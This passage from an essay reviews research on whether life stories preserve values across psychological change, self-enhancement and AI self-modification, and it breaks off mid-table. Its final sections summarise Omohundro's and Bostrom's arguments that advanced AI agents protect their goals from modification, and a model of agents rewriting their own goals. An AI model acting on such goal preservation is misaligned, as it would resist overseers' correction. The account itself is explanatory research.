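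*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for twelve years. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,875 Australians twice. Two smaller studies focused on younger adults. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) tracked German peace activists from an average age of 28 to 46.

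| Study | Time between surveys | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Leijen and colleagues | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average |
| Leijen and colleagues | 12 years | 0.44 on average |
| Lake and colleagues | 2 years | 0.55 on average |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 4 years, twice | 0.69, then 0.77 on average |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | about 3.5 years, five times | 0.48 to 0.69 |

Noise in people's answers probably explains much of why the Dutch correlations look low. The average correlation was 0.53 between surveys one year apart and almost the same between surveys three years apart. If people's values had been drifting steadily, the three-year figure should have been clearly lower. If 0.53 is roughly the highest correlation this questionnaire could show, the twelve-year figure of 0.44 is about 83% of the maximum. This rough correction suggests that most people's values changed only modestly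 in twelve years.

Young people's values change more. In the Dutch study, the generation born between 1980 and 1992 reordered its values the most, and *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, by Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel, reports correlations of only 0.30 to 0.56 between adolescents' values three years apart. Such correlations also don't show change that a whole group makes together. The German activists gradually came to care more about social order, politeness and tradition, but a correlation would not show this if they had all changed at the same rate.

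People hold on best to the values they care about most. Lake and colleagues showed participants sets of five values and asked them to choose the most and least important in each. The importance people gave to wealth, for example, had a correlation of 0.57 across two years overall, but 0.92 among people who ranked it high and 0.25 among people who ranked it low. Seventeen of the twenty values followed this pattern, whereas personality traits were about equally stable at every level. An upgraded mind that ranks its town first might keep that value more reliably than one that ranks it ninth.

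Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on their most important values, and that each act strengthens the value behind it. Their explanation resembles Velleman's loop between story and action, but habit could also strengthen values without a story. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, because nearly everyone surveyed presumably had a life story. They also measured stated values, which match people's choices only moderately well.

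### What conversion changes

Conversion should be a harder test than a few ordinary years. In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that conversion has little effect on basic traits, such as how sociable or anxious someone is, but can transform people's goals, attitudes and sense of who they are. This fits McAdams's separation of traits from values and life stories.

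Much of the older evidence came from converts' recollections, and new converts may not describe their old lives fairly. *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues) avoided this problem by questioning people before anyone knew who would convert. The study followed 455 non-Christian Chinese adults, most of them young, and 46 became Protestants within three years. It compared these converts with 92 similar people who stayed non-Christian and 92 who were Christian throughout.

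The converts' personalities changed no more than those of the other two groups, but some of their values did. They came to care more about benevolence (the welfare of people close to them), while both other groups came to care less about it. Their interest in achievement fell more than the other groups' did. They also came to care less about conformity, perhaps because becoming a Christian in a largely secular society meant going against the people around them. Tradition seemed to matter more to them, but answers to the questions measuring it correlated poorly with one another.

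The changes were modest: for each value that shifted, differences between the groups explained only about 4 to 6% of the variation in how people changed. With 46 converts and ten values tested, one or two of the results could also be due to chance. A convert's earlier self might well have approved of some of the changes. A young man drawn to a church because its members were kind could have welcomed becoming kinder, so a convert's values can be stable in the relevant sense even if his questionnaire scores have changed.

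A larger study found little change outside religion. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used eleven rounds of a survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults, of whom 181 converted to Christianity and 450 left it. The converts became slightly less emotionally stable, outgoing and agreeable around the time they converted. The study covered traits, well-being and religious life, so it can't show whether the converts' other priorities changed.

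As they approached conversion, the converts attended services and prayed more often, but their belief in God did not increase. For many of them, then, religious practice seems to have changed before they called themselves Christians. If people usually start to live differently before they describe themselves differently, a convert's new story would partly be an explanation of changes already under way. This is only an inference, because nobody recorded the stories these people were telling at each stage.

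### How converts retell their lives

Sociologists have paid more attention than psychologists to what converts say about their pasts. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) studied American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. Snow spent a year and a half taking part in the movement and listening to its members. He and Machalek used the term "biographical reconstruction" for the distinctive way converts talked about their earlier lives.

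Converts keep the events of their lives but reinterpret them. One man remembered believing he could be happy without possessions, but now thought he had been "totally blind" to his misery. A woman who had attended protests about a year earlier said she had only thought she was supporting the right cause. Snow and Machalek describe this pattern with the phrase "Then I thought... now I know," which they take from the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann. Converts also sometimes exaggerate or invent parts of the past to make it fit, though Snow and Machalek stress that the converts aren't trying to deceive anyone.

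Someone who tells such a story still remembers the old values but no longer feels bound by them. The protester could still say what she had marched for, and she wouldn't be embarrassed if a friend reminded her of it, because she had already explained it as a mistake. The upgraded mind could dismiss its years of guarding the town in the same way.

One problem with using these accounts as evidence is that Snow and Machalek propose to identify converts by the way they talk, so their converts reconstruct their biographies by definition. Someone who quietly joined the movement and saw no break with her old life would not count as a convert. McKinnon, a sociologist of religion, points out the broader problem that theories of why people convert rest mostly on these same reconstructed stories.

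Before-and-after measurements show how misleading such stories can be. Hui and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Peter Halama and Mária Lačná, in which converts and people who knew them well rated the converts' current personalities and, from memory, their personalities before conversion. Both groups reported that the converts had become calmer, more outgoing, kinder and more conscientious. Neither Hui's team nor Bleidorn's found improvements like these when they measured people's traits in advance. The studies involved different countries and churches, so the converts in Halama and Lačná's study may really have changed more, but many of them probably also remembered themselves as worse than they had been.

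Conversions often need other people's support to last. Snow and Machalek contrast the eighteenth-century preachers John Wesley and George Whitefield. Wesley organised his converts into small societies that met to instruct and encourage one another. Whitefield mostly preached and moved on, and late in life he called his followers "a rope of sand". If Whitefield was right, a dramatic change of heart and a story about it were not enough to keep new values in place. Wesley's followers also had neighbours who expected them to keep living by those values. Schechtman's later theory leaves room for this kind of outside support.

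Leaving a religion is not simply the reverse of converting to one. The Psychologist describes a study in which some people who gave up their faith became less anxious and others did not. The study's researchers warn against any theory that predicts the same change in everyone who leaves.

### Misremembering old opinions

Unlike converts, people who change their minds about a single issue often don't know that they have changed. George Goethals and Richard Reckman showed this in a 1973 experiment, which PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* retells. They asked high school students for their opinions on a range of social issues, including whether to bus children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to integrate black and white pupils. A couple of weeks later, they invited some of the students to discuss busing in small groups.

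Everyone in a group had the same opinion except one student, who was secretly working for the experimenters and came with strong arguments for the other side. After hearing him, students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it turned against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers as exactly as possible, and said they would check these against the original forms.

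Students who had not been in a discussion recalled their answers accurately. Those whose opinions had shifted recalled answers close to their new opinions, and the former supporters of busing remembered, on average, having opposed it from the start. None of them said the discussion had changed their mind. Knowing that a written record existed didn't help them, because they couldn't read it.

Later research supports the basic finding. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams reported in 2018 that people who read a one-sided text about spanking children shifted their views, then misremembered their original views as closer to their new ones. Gregory Markus found something similar outside the laboratory in 1986, among Americans surveyed about political issues in 1973 and again in 1982. When asked in 1982 to recall their 1973 answers, they generally gave answers closer to their current opinions than to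 what they had said in 1973.

The evidence from a related 1970 experiment is weaker. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinion about how much control students should have over university courses. The students' opinions moved towards their essays, and they remembered their old opinions as matching the new ones. The usual explanation is that people who freely choose to argue against their own view feel uncomfortable and change the view to relieve the discomfort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a test of this method with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories.

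Writing the essay shifted people's opinions in that test, but it made no difference whether they felt free to refuse. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, conclude that the method's reliability is in serious doubt. But their criticism concerns why opinions change, and the laboratories didn't test whether people misremember their earlier opinions. Goethals and Reckman's discussion groups also didn't depend on the disputed method.

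People can also remember more change than occurred. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross asked university students to rate their own study skills, then randomly assigned them to a three-week course on studying or to a waiting list. Afterwards, everyone tried to recall their first ratings. The students on the waiting list showed no consistent error, but those who had taken the course recalled rating their skills lower than they actually had.

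The course did not improve the students' grades, but they could still feel that they had made progress because they remembered starting out worse than they had. Six months later, they also remembered getting better grades for that term than they had. Halama and Lačná's converts may similarly have remembered their old personalities as worse than they were.

Ross later proposed one explanation for both kinds of error. People often can't retrieve an old opinion directly, so they start from what they think now and adjust it by how much they believe they have changed. Most people assume their political opinions are steady, so Goethals and Reckman's students adjusted too little. Someone who has just finished a course or had a religious conversion expects to have improved, and so adjusts too much.

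None of these experiments directly concerned the values people hold dearest. A student may have no settled opinion about busing, and what he once said about it is easier to forget than giving up a career to care for his mother. The results are best read as showing what can happen when no striking event reminds people of what they used to think. Many small changes in priorities probably happen without such an event.

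### Defending answers one never gave

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues misled people about their own choices. They showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. Most people failed to notice and explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

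People can also be misled about their own moral opinions. In a study published in 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral principles and current moral issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

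*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) applied this approach to voters in a close Swedish election between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. The researchers asked people how they intended to vote, gave them a survey on issues that divided the two sides, and secretly altered their answers to put them in the opposite camp. Participants then explained the altered answers and saw a summary of their supposed position. They noticed at most 22% of the changes, and 92% of participants accepted the false summary.

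When the researchers asked about voting again, up to 48% of participants were open to switching sides, far more than ordinary polls suggested. But being open to a switch is much less than making one, and the researchers didn't observe how anyone voted. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran similar tests in Argentina, in person and online, for *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Participants there also accepted altered answers, but their voting intentions didn't change.

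The Argentine participants were less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Some trace of their original opinion apparently remained and made the false answer feel slightly wrong. Rieznik and colleagues also found that people's confidence and the strength of their agreement or disagreement distinguished answers that were easy to alter from those that were very hard to alter. This matches Lake's finding that people keep their most important values longest.

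An altered answer can also become a memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people watched a short film and answered questions about it. The researchers then altered some of the answers and asked people to justify them. When people didn't notice an alteration, their answer on a later questionnaire had moved in the false direction 68% of the time. They changed unaltered answers 19% of the time. But people have less reason to protect their memories of a film than their own convictions.

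### Can a new story change what people want?

So far, the evidence mostly fits the idea that people change first and then adjust their stories. But in the altered-answer experiments, researchers first change what people believe about themselves. If people's opinions then shift, the false belief may well be the cause. *Depolarizing American voters* describes an experiment in which researchers told voters that their survey answers were more moderate than they really were. Voters who accepted this false feedback came to see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for a while.

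In a stronger test in 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of their participants' answers on political issues, and people corrected only about half of the reversals. Some participants only confirmed their answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. When asked about the same issues later in the session and again a week afterwards, both groups had moved towards the false answers. Those who had argued for the false answers moved considerably more, and a second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

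This is fairly direct evidence that a mistaken belief about one's opinion can change that opinion. It supports the part of Velleman's theory in which people change to fit their self-descriptions. But the self-description that changed people's opinions here was false and only a few minutes old. A genuine record could presumably move people back towards their old opinions in the same way, which would help to keep values stable, but only if they saw the record and recognised it as theirs. A week is also too short to show what happens over a lifetime.

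Jonathan Adler studied whether changes in people's stories about themselves come before changes in their mental health. In research published in 2012, 47 adults wrote about themselves before they began psychotherapy and after each session, up to twelve times in all, and completed a measure of mental health each time. Adler's team scored nearly 600 of these accounts for coherence, meaning how well the parts of the story fit together, and for agency, meaning how much the writers presented themselves as in control of their lives.

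Both scores rose during therapy, but only the rise in agency was linked to better mental health. People also tended to start writing as if they were in charge of their lives before they felt better. This is some of the best evidence that a life story does more than record what has already happened.

The study doesn't show that writing more confidently caused people's symptoms to improve. A good therapy session might make people write more confidently the same day and improve their symptoms weeks later, even if the writing has no effect of its own. The study had no comparison group whose stories stayed the same, and it measured mental health instead of values. People whose stories became more coherent were also no more likely to get better, which weakens the case that a well-connected story will protect a mind.

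### Feeling connected to one's past

Besides telling a story about the past, people can feel more or less connected to it. In their 2023 review *Self-Continuity*, Constantine Sedikides, Emily Hong and Tim Wildschut define self-continuity as a subjective sense of connection between one's past and present selves, between one's present and future selves, or among all three. Because it is a feeling, a person could have it strongly even if their values had changed a great deal.

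Feeling connected to a future self appears to influence choices. In 2011 Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky told some graduating students that people's identities change a lot at that stage of life, and others that they stay much the same. The students told to expect change were less willing to wait for a larger reward, presumably because they felt the money would go to someone less like them. A mind that felt close to its future self might likewise upgrade itself more carefully, because what happened to that self would matter more to it.

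Making an effort for a future self is different from keeping that self's values the same. A student might save money for a future self whose politics she would dislike. Feeling connected to the past is more relevant to whether old values last, but experiments show that this feeling is easy to produce. People who spend a few minutes thinking about a nostalgic event usually report more continuity with their past than people who think about an ordinary one, though their values have not become more stable in that time.

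Feeling a break with the past sometimes helps people return to their old values. Hyoun Kim and Michael Wohl found in 2015 that people with gambling problems who felt cut off from who they used to be were more nostalgic for their lives before gambling and readier to change. A gambler who feels that he has always been like this has no earlier self to go back to. A mind that noticed it no longer cared about the town might be in a similar position to the nostalgic gambler if it still wanted to care, but if it felt perfectly continuous, it might see nothing to repair.

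### When the story slows change and when it follows

A life story can slow a change in values only if the person notices that the two conflict. Someone who remembers promising never to cross a picket line will notice the conflict when a better-paid job requires crossing one. The participants who corrected their altered survey answers had noticed such a conflict, so they had no false answer to defend. This doesn't clearly prove that memory protected their opinions, because strong opinions are both easier to remember and harder to change. Still, it shows that a life story could help preserve values that matter a great deal to the person and that they can recall clearly.

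People may never notice a conflict between a new opinion and their life story if their memory of the old opinion changes too. Goethals and Reckman's students could not object to abandoning their old view of busing, because they thought their new view was their old one. Converts do see a difference, but they tell a life story in which the change was an improvement. In both cases, the life story does little to prevent the change.

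Researchers would have to collect people's life stories, values and conduct every few weeks, starting well before anyone converted, to find out whether the story or the values and conduct usually change first. If a churchgoer began to give away more money while still describing himself as an ordinary sceptic, the story would be following the change. If he first began to describe his old life as empty and only later gave more, the story might be helping to cause the change. Hui's team measured values only at the beginning and end of three years, Bleidorn's team tracked religious practice without stories, and Adler tracked stories without values.

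Ross's explanation of biased memory suggests why people's sense of continuity can survive whichever comes first. If people work out what they used to think by starting from what they think now, the past they reconstruct will always connect to the present. Looking back, people whose values have slowly changed can find a life that leads naturally to where they are, just as people whose values have stayed the same can. Over twenty upgrades, a mind that remembered this way could reconstruct its past from its current values each time and never notice how far it had moved from the first version. The mind that cares about the town has one advantage over people, because its notes are accurate and it can read them.

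## Would a great gain in intelligence cut a mind off from its own past?

Accurate notes about its past help a mind only if it reads them. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people who radically enhanced themselves might lose interest in their earlier lives. He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the current human range, but rejects improvements far beyond it, such as living for a thousand years or thinking a thousand times faster.

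### How a stronger mind could lose its memories

The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, breaks Agar's argument into three premises. First, people's memories of their lives are integral to their identity. Second, remembering an event means rebuilding it with the knowledge, skills and interests a person has now. Third, radical enhancement would change these so much that the person might be unable or unwilling to rebuild the old memories. Agar concludes that radical enhancement could undermine identity, and that people would be wise to avoid the risk. Danaher thinks the argument works whether "identity" means being literally the same person or having a future worth caring about.

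Agar illustrates the second premise with Ronald Reagan, who reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar speculates that Alzheimer's disease had left some traces of the presidency but had taken away the background knowledge Reagan needed to make sense of them. Danaher's own example involves a gain in ability. He had cycled 120 kilometres that morning and was proud of it, but a radically enhanced Danaher might consider the ride as trivial as a walk in the park and not bother to remember it.

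Reagan couldn't rebuild his memories, whereas the enhanced cyclist could but wouldn't care to. Enhancement seems less likely to make a mind unable to remember, since a mind that gains knowledge can usually keep what it already knew. If enhancement instead makes the cyclist unwilling to remember, his values change first, and the memory fades because the ride no longer matters to him. Making him remember every kilometre would not make him proud of the ride again. Agar's argument therefore gives little support to the hope that preserving autobiographical memories would preserve a mind's values, because a mind may keep those memories only while it still holds the values.

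The evidence for the third premise is weak. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it speculative psychology and suggests that enhancement might instead strengthen people's memories of their own lives. Forgetting trivial things makes most sense for a brain with limited capacity, and a mind with plenty of storage might keep them all. Agar relies partly on Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, in which a woman called Anaplian leaves a world with sixteenth-century technology and acquires great strength, new senses and control over pain. She comes to care less and less about who she used to be. But her people were backward and patriarchal, as Danaher points out, so she had other reasons to stop caring about her old self.

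Danaher compares the decision to enhance with a game against one's future self. Someone who wants to stay healthy can't rely on a future self who is addicted to cigarettes, so it is safer never to start smoking, or to limit that self's options in advance. Someone considering radical enhancement can't rely on their future self either. Agar adds that people care more about their future than their past, and an enhanced person would probably have the same bias. So a person who badly wanted to stay connected to their present life before the change would want this less afterwards, when they had the power to maintain the connection.

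### The Body Snatchers

Agar also compares radical enhancement to the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. The reviewer writes that the victims keep all their personal memories but have the aliens' values. They no longer feel love or ambition, think life is much better without them, and try to convert everyone else.

Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar doesn't think it is objectively bad to be one of these "pod people", who are satisfied with their lives. But Agar does think a human would be making a mistake by becoming one, even if they knew they would be glad afterwards. In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Agar (2018) argues that people facing such a change should prioritize their present attitudes over the ones they expect to have later. The change is then judged from the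 original mind's standpoint, as it is in any test of whether that mind's values have been stable.

Agar's theory of memory doesn't explain what is wrong in the case of the pod people, because they have forgotten nothing. A film can't show that a real enhancement would spare people's memories and replace their values, but such an enhancement is easy to imagine. The upgraded mind might likewise remember its town as clearly as a pod person remembers a husband or wife, in which case strengthening its memory wouldn't help the town.

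The reviewer is less sure that people should trust their horror at such changes. In the 1950s many Americans regarded Communists as brainwashed, and white southerners who supported segregation thought the civil rights movement threatened their fundamental values. Agar's advice would protect those values too. This is a fair objection to treating stability as always good. But a committed segregationist who came to support equality would still have lost a value, as did Tobia's cruel man who became kind.

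Davies thinks Agar puts too much weight on values being human. A young radical might dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, although ruthless capitalism is entirely human. Someone who found their own emotions deeply troubling might lose little by joining the pod people. Davies's version of the argument depends instead on how much a value matters to the person who holds it. It also applies to a mind that was never human, such as the one that cares about the town.

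### Growing up

Nearly every adult has already been through one great gain in intelligence, by growing up. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who think people resist enhancement partly out of an irrational attachment to the way things are, compare enhancement to this change. *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains that people lose their childish interests when they grow up, but most are glad it happened. Bostrom and Ord ask why a second growing up, from human adulthood to something beyond it, wouldn't be just as welcome.

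Being glad afterwards doesn't show that values survived, since the pod people are glad too. Growing up is still a useful test because people keep some childhood concerns and lose others. Leijen and colleagues cite research in which children as young as five could tell different values apart, and other work suggesting that priorities become relatively stable after childhood. *Gifted kids turn 50* (Brasher, 2019) describes a Vanderbilt University study of nearly 700 gifted adolescents, whose test scores and personal values strongly predicted the fields in which they would be eminent by age 50. Decades of learning evidently had not erased their early priorities. But they were exceptionally able to begin with, and a person's field of work is only a rough sign of what they care about.

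Memory doesn't seem to determine which concerns last. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, notes that people on average remember nothing from before their third birthday. Yet most still love the parents who looked after them in those years. Parents usually keep renewing the bond, so the early feeling may not have lasted by itself, but the bond clearly doesn't depend on remembering how it began. Adults can also vividly remember a toy they once couldn't sleep without and not want it back.

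A broad interest may survive enhancement better than attachment to a particular thing. Davies gives the example of a music lover who loses interest in Bach after a radical enhancement because she prefers music too complex for anyone to imagine today. She would probably still love music. But people want to keep a particular husband, not just companionship, and the mind in the flood cares about one particular town. After enhancement, it could still care about human settlements in general and yet let that town flood.

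### Agar's answer

Agar gives two reasons why growing up is a poor guide to radical enhancement. Children change gradually and learn skills through effort, whereas an implant might replace the parts of the brain responsible for mathematics and provide the ability at once. He also thinks growing up is worth its losses because it ends in adulthood, when people have the resources to make "final and decisive plans" about their lives. Children's plans lack that authority, which is why a responsible parent won't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army when the adult that child becomes will know better.

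An adult who expected radical enhancement would be in the same position as the eight-year-old. Each of their present commitments would be provisional, because a later self whose values they couldn't predict might reject it, and they would have no posthuman parents to guide them. If the enhanced self then expected to enhance itself again, its plans would lack authority too, and the person might never leave the child's position. For the mind with the town, the damage could therefore begin before any upgrade. It might see little reason to repair the levee this year if its twentieth version may think the whole project childish.

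Danaher objects that Agar assumes what he needs to prove by almost defining adulthood as the stage after which nobody should change their values. Danaher also doubts that one stage of a life automatically has authority over another. He thinks the lack of guides is a weak objection to enhancement, since the first people to enhance themselves could guide those who followed.

In a published reply, *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) says that adulthood depends on rational capacities, which give adults their authority. He argues that because most children want to grow up, it is reasonable to judge their choices by what their adult selves will know. But adults who don't plan to become posthuman can ignore an imagined superior being's opinion that their marriages, or their lifelong passion for Jane Austen, are worthless.

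The reply makes Agar's position clearer, but it doesn't distinguish knowing more from caring about the right things. An adult knows more about marriage than a child. A vastly more intelligent mind would also know more about levees, which is a good reason to let it decide how to protect the town but no reason to let it decide whether the town matters. So a mind that plans to upgrade itself need not treat its present values as provisional in the way Agar fears.

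Davies thinks people could also escape perpetual childhood by stopping their upgrades. If an endless beach got slightly better the further one walked, someone who always walked on would never enjoy it, but most people would pick a reasonable spot and sit down. A mind could likewise stop after five upgrades, although the fifth version would have to keep to that decision while able to see what a sixth could do.

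Danaher raised two further cases, and Agar largely accepted both. The first is children born posthuman, who would have no earlier human values to lose. Agar agrees that there is nothing inferior about being posthuman, and says the same of being a chimpanzee, but his own values give him reason not to become either. The second is someone whose only way to avoid death is radical enhancement. Agar replies that it can then be right to take the risk, as it can be right to jump from a car speeding towards a cliff. His argument therefore applies to minds that already have values to lose and have a safe alternative to enhancement.

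### Fifty small upgrades

Danaher also asks why people couldn't become posthuman gradually, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar answers that dementia would still be worth preventing if it came on slowly. Dementia is an imperfect comparison because it destroys abilities, but small losses do add up, as they did for the mind that kept 90% of its values at each upgrade. They also add up when a mind can lose every kind of link to its past.

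Suppose a mind starts with 1,000 memories, beliefs, intentions, traits and values, and each new version keeps 95% of the original ones that its predecessor still had. The second version has 950 of them and the third about 902. The fifteenth is the first to have fewer than half, and the fiftieth, after 49 upgrades, has 1,000 × 0.95⁴⁹, or about 81. Only 8% of the direct links to the first version remain by then, even though no single upgrade breaks Parfit's chain of psychological continuity.

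The calculation assumes that lost links never return, that every link counts equally and that each remaining link is equally likely to be lost at every upgrade. The last assumption matters most. If the mind protected 400 of its links and lost 5% of the others each time, the fiftieth version would still have about 449 of the original 1,000. People seem to hold on longest to the values they rank highest, so a real mind might have a protected core like this.

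Even the 8% figure doesn't show what would happen to the town, because it doesn't show which links a mind would lose. If 20 of the original links concern the town, the 81 that remain could include all of them or none, though random loss would leave one or two on average. A mind could forget nearly everything about its early life and still guard the levee, or remember the town vividly and have no wish to save it.

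Davies describes a gradual change that people might object to beforehand but not afterwards. A young couple deeply in love go into politics and slowly drift apart, until they stay married only to impress voters. By then they consider their early love naive and are content with what they have. If they had foreseen this, they would have had strong reasons to resist it, even though no single step was terrible.

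Going slowly does have advantages. A couple who change gradually can influence each other along the way, as Davies points out, and a mind's neighbours could do the same. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, is more sympathetic to radical enhancement than Agar but also favours small steps, with a chance to take stock after each. How useful this is depends on which versions the mind compares. If each version checked itself only against the one before it, it would find 95% of the links intact every time. The fifteenth version would see the problem only by comparing itself with the first.

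Brennan proposes a slower route in which no individual changes radically. Each generation would receive only a moderate enhancement, some of it before birth or in infancy, when a child has few settled values to disturb. After many generations, people might be far more capable than anyone is today. This would spare each person the experience Agar fears, but it wouldn't help a single mind that wants to undergo the whole change itself.

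### Choosing what one will care about

Thinking carefully before each upgrade may not be enough to keep a mind out of trouble, if the philosopher L. A. Paul is right. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines being offered a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have accepted, and they say life now has a meaning they can't explain to a mere human. But their enthusiasm reflects what vampires want, and she has to decide as a human.

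In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned without going through it, and also changes what they care about most. Having a first child can do both. The usual way to make a big decision is to imagine each possible future, judge how good it would be and allow for how likely it is. Would-be parents can't do this properly if they can't know what parenthood will be like for them. They also have to decide whether to judge parenthood by their current preferences or by those they will have afterwards.

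Several philosophers think such choices can still be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts an example by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box enjoys it, though nobody can describe what it is like. It seems reasonable to look. Paul replies that people who rely on others' reactions are no longer choosing based on what the experience would be like for themselves.

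Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, with a weight for each. In a simplified example, a mind rates staying as it is at 9 out of 10 and upgrading at 2, while its upgraded self would rate them at 1 and 10. With equal weights, staying averages 5 and upgrading 6, so the mind should upgrade. If the present self gets 60% of the weight, staying scores 5.8 and upgrading 5.2, so it should not. With these ratings, the answer depends entirely on the future self's weight. The method also assumes that both selves rate on the same scale, which Paul questions.

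Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover who one will become. That question may suit someone deciding whether to have a child, but a mind that wants to protect a town can't regard its own future indifference as an interesting discovery while people's homes are at stake. It needs to know whether it will still protect the town when the river rises, not how the upgrade will feel, and the behaviour of other upgraded minds would be good evidence of that. If 90 out of 100 similar minds had abandoned their towns after upgrading, it should refuse the upgrade, however happy those minds claimed to be.

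The first mind to try a radical upgrade would have no such evidence. Blackford makes a similar point about people, who can watch doctors or parents before deciding to become doctors or parents themselves. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiring to a role one partly understands and setting out on an adventure to see what happens. For now, radical enhancement would be an adventure. Even a complete memory of its past wouldn't help the first mind much, because nothing in that past shows what so large a change would do to it.

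### Would a perfect record help?

Danaher expects that recordings would prevent radically enhanced people from forgetting their past selves altogether, because they could look back whenever they wanted. Recordings would therefore help a mind that could no longer rebuild its memories, but not one that had lost interest in them.

*Could You Merge With AI* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) discusses lifelogs, which record a person's experiences from their own point of view. SenseCam, for example, is a small camera worn around the neck that takes a picture at set intervals or when its sensor detects a change. Software can then edit the pictures into a story. Turner and Schneider think lifelogs could strengthen psychological continuity by restoring memories that people would otherwise have lost, as a diary might for someone with Alzheimer's disease.

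Turner and Schneider are less sure that lifelogs support narrative identity, which many philosophers think requires people to interpret their own lives. If a device chooses the important scenes and connects them, the result may be closer to a biography than an autobiography. They also consider the reply that it may not matter who puts the story together, as long as the person can use it to explain their life.

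A biography might sometimes keep values stable better than an autobiography. People tend to reconstruct their old opinions from their current ones, and an enhanced mind that edited its own lifelog could do the same with its whole life. If it cared mainly about astronomy, it might keep every night at the telescope and delete its records of the floods. A fixed program written by the first version could keep selecting those records, whatever later versions found interesting.

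Nobody has shown that watching such a record would revive a lost concern. An experiment could test this by giving identical upgrades to two groups of minds that both keep their ordinary memories, showing only one group its early recordings, and comparing how many in each group still protect their towns.

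## Could a self-improving agent protect its values without a life story?

A mind that can predict the effects of an upgrade has a reason to keep its current concerns, so it may not need to revive them later. If it cares about its town today, it can foresee that a version of itself that didn't care would let the town flood. That would be bad by its current values, so it should avoid upgrades likely to produce such a version. This reasoning requires only the mind's current values and a forecast, so it would work even if the mind had forgotten all the floods it had fought.

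### Why an agent would guard its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any advanced AI system will protect its goals from modification unless something explicitly counteracts this tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a presentation of the paper, he explains that when a system changes its own software, it changes everything it will do afterwards. A faster algorithm would help it forever, but a subtle change to its goals could make it behave badly forever, judged by its current goals. For example, an agent that loves books might become one that burns them. The system therefore has reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything.

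Nick Bostrom calls this aim "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He limits it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent agent will readily change its other goals when it learns something new, as the upgraded mind did when it stopped maintaining a levee that trapped floodwater. Bostrom also warns against picturing the aim as an urge, because an agent can have good reasons to do something without feeling a drive to do it, as most people do with their tax returns.

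Bostrom adds that software agents might one day swap memories, download skills and copy themselves. He thinks it would then make more sense, for some purposes, to tell them apart by their final values than by their memories. This reverses Locke's view, and it fits the argument, because an agent that could keep only its past or its goals would normally keep its goals.

Agents may sometimes have reason to change their final goals. An agent that nobody trusts could make keeping its agreements a final goal and let others verify the change. Omohundro's talk describes an agent that makes itself value revenge to deter attacks. An agent might also simply want to become more compassionate. These changes do not count as value drift, because the earlier agent chooses them for its own reasons.

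### Three ways to judge a change

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Its policy is the rule that picks each action based on everything it has done and observed so far. Its utility function, *u*, gives each history a score from 0 to 1. The agent adds up its scores over time, multiplying each by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1, once for every step of delay. Each action also sets the agent's policy or utility function for the next step, so the agent can rewrite itself at any step.

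Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they judge the future.

| Agent | Goals it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later goals | Either | Rewrites its goals so that everything satisfies them |
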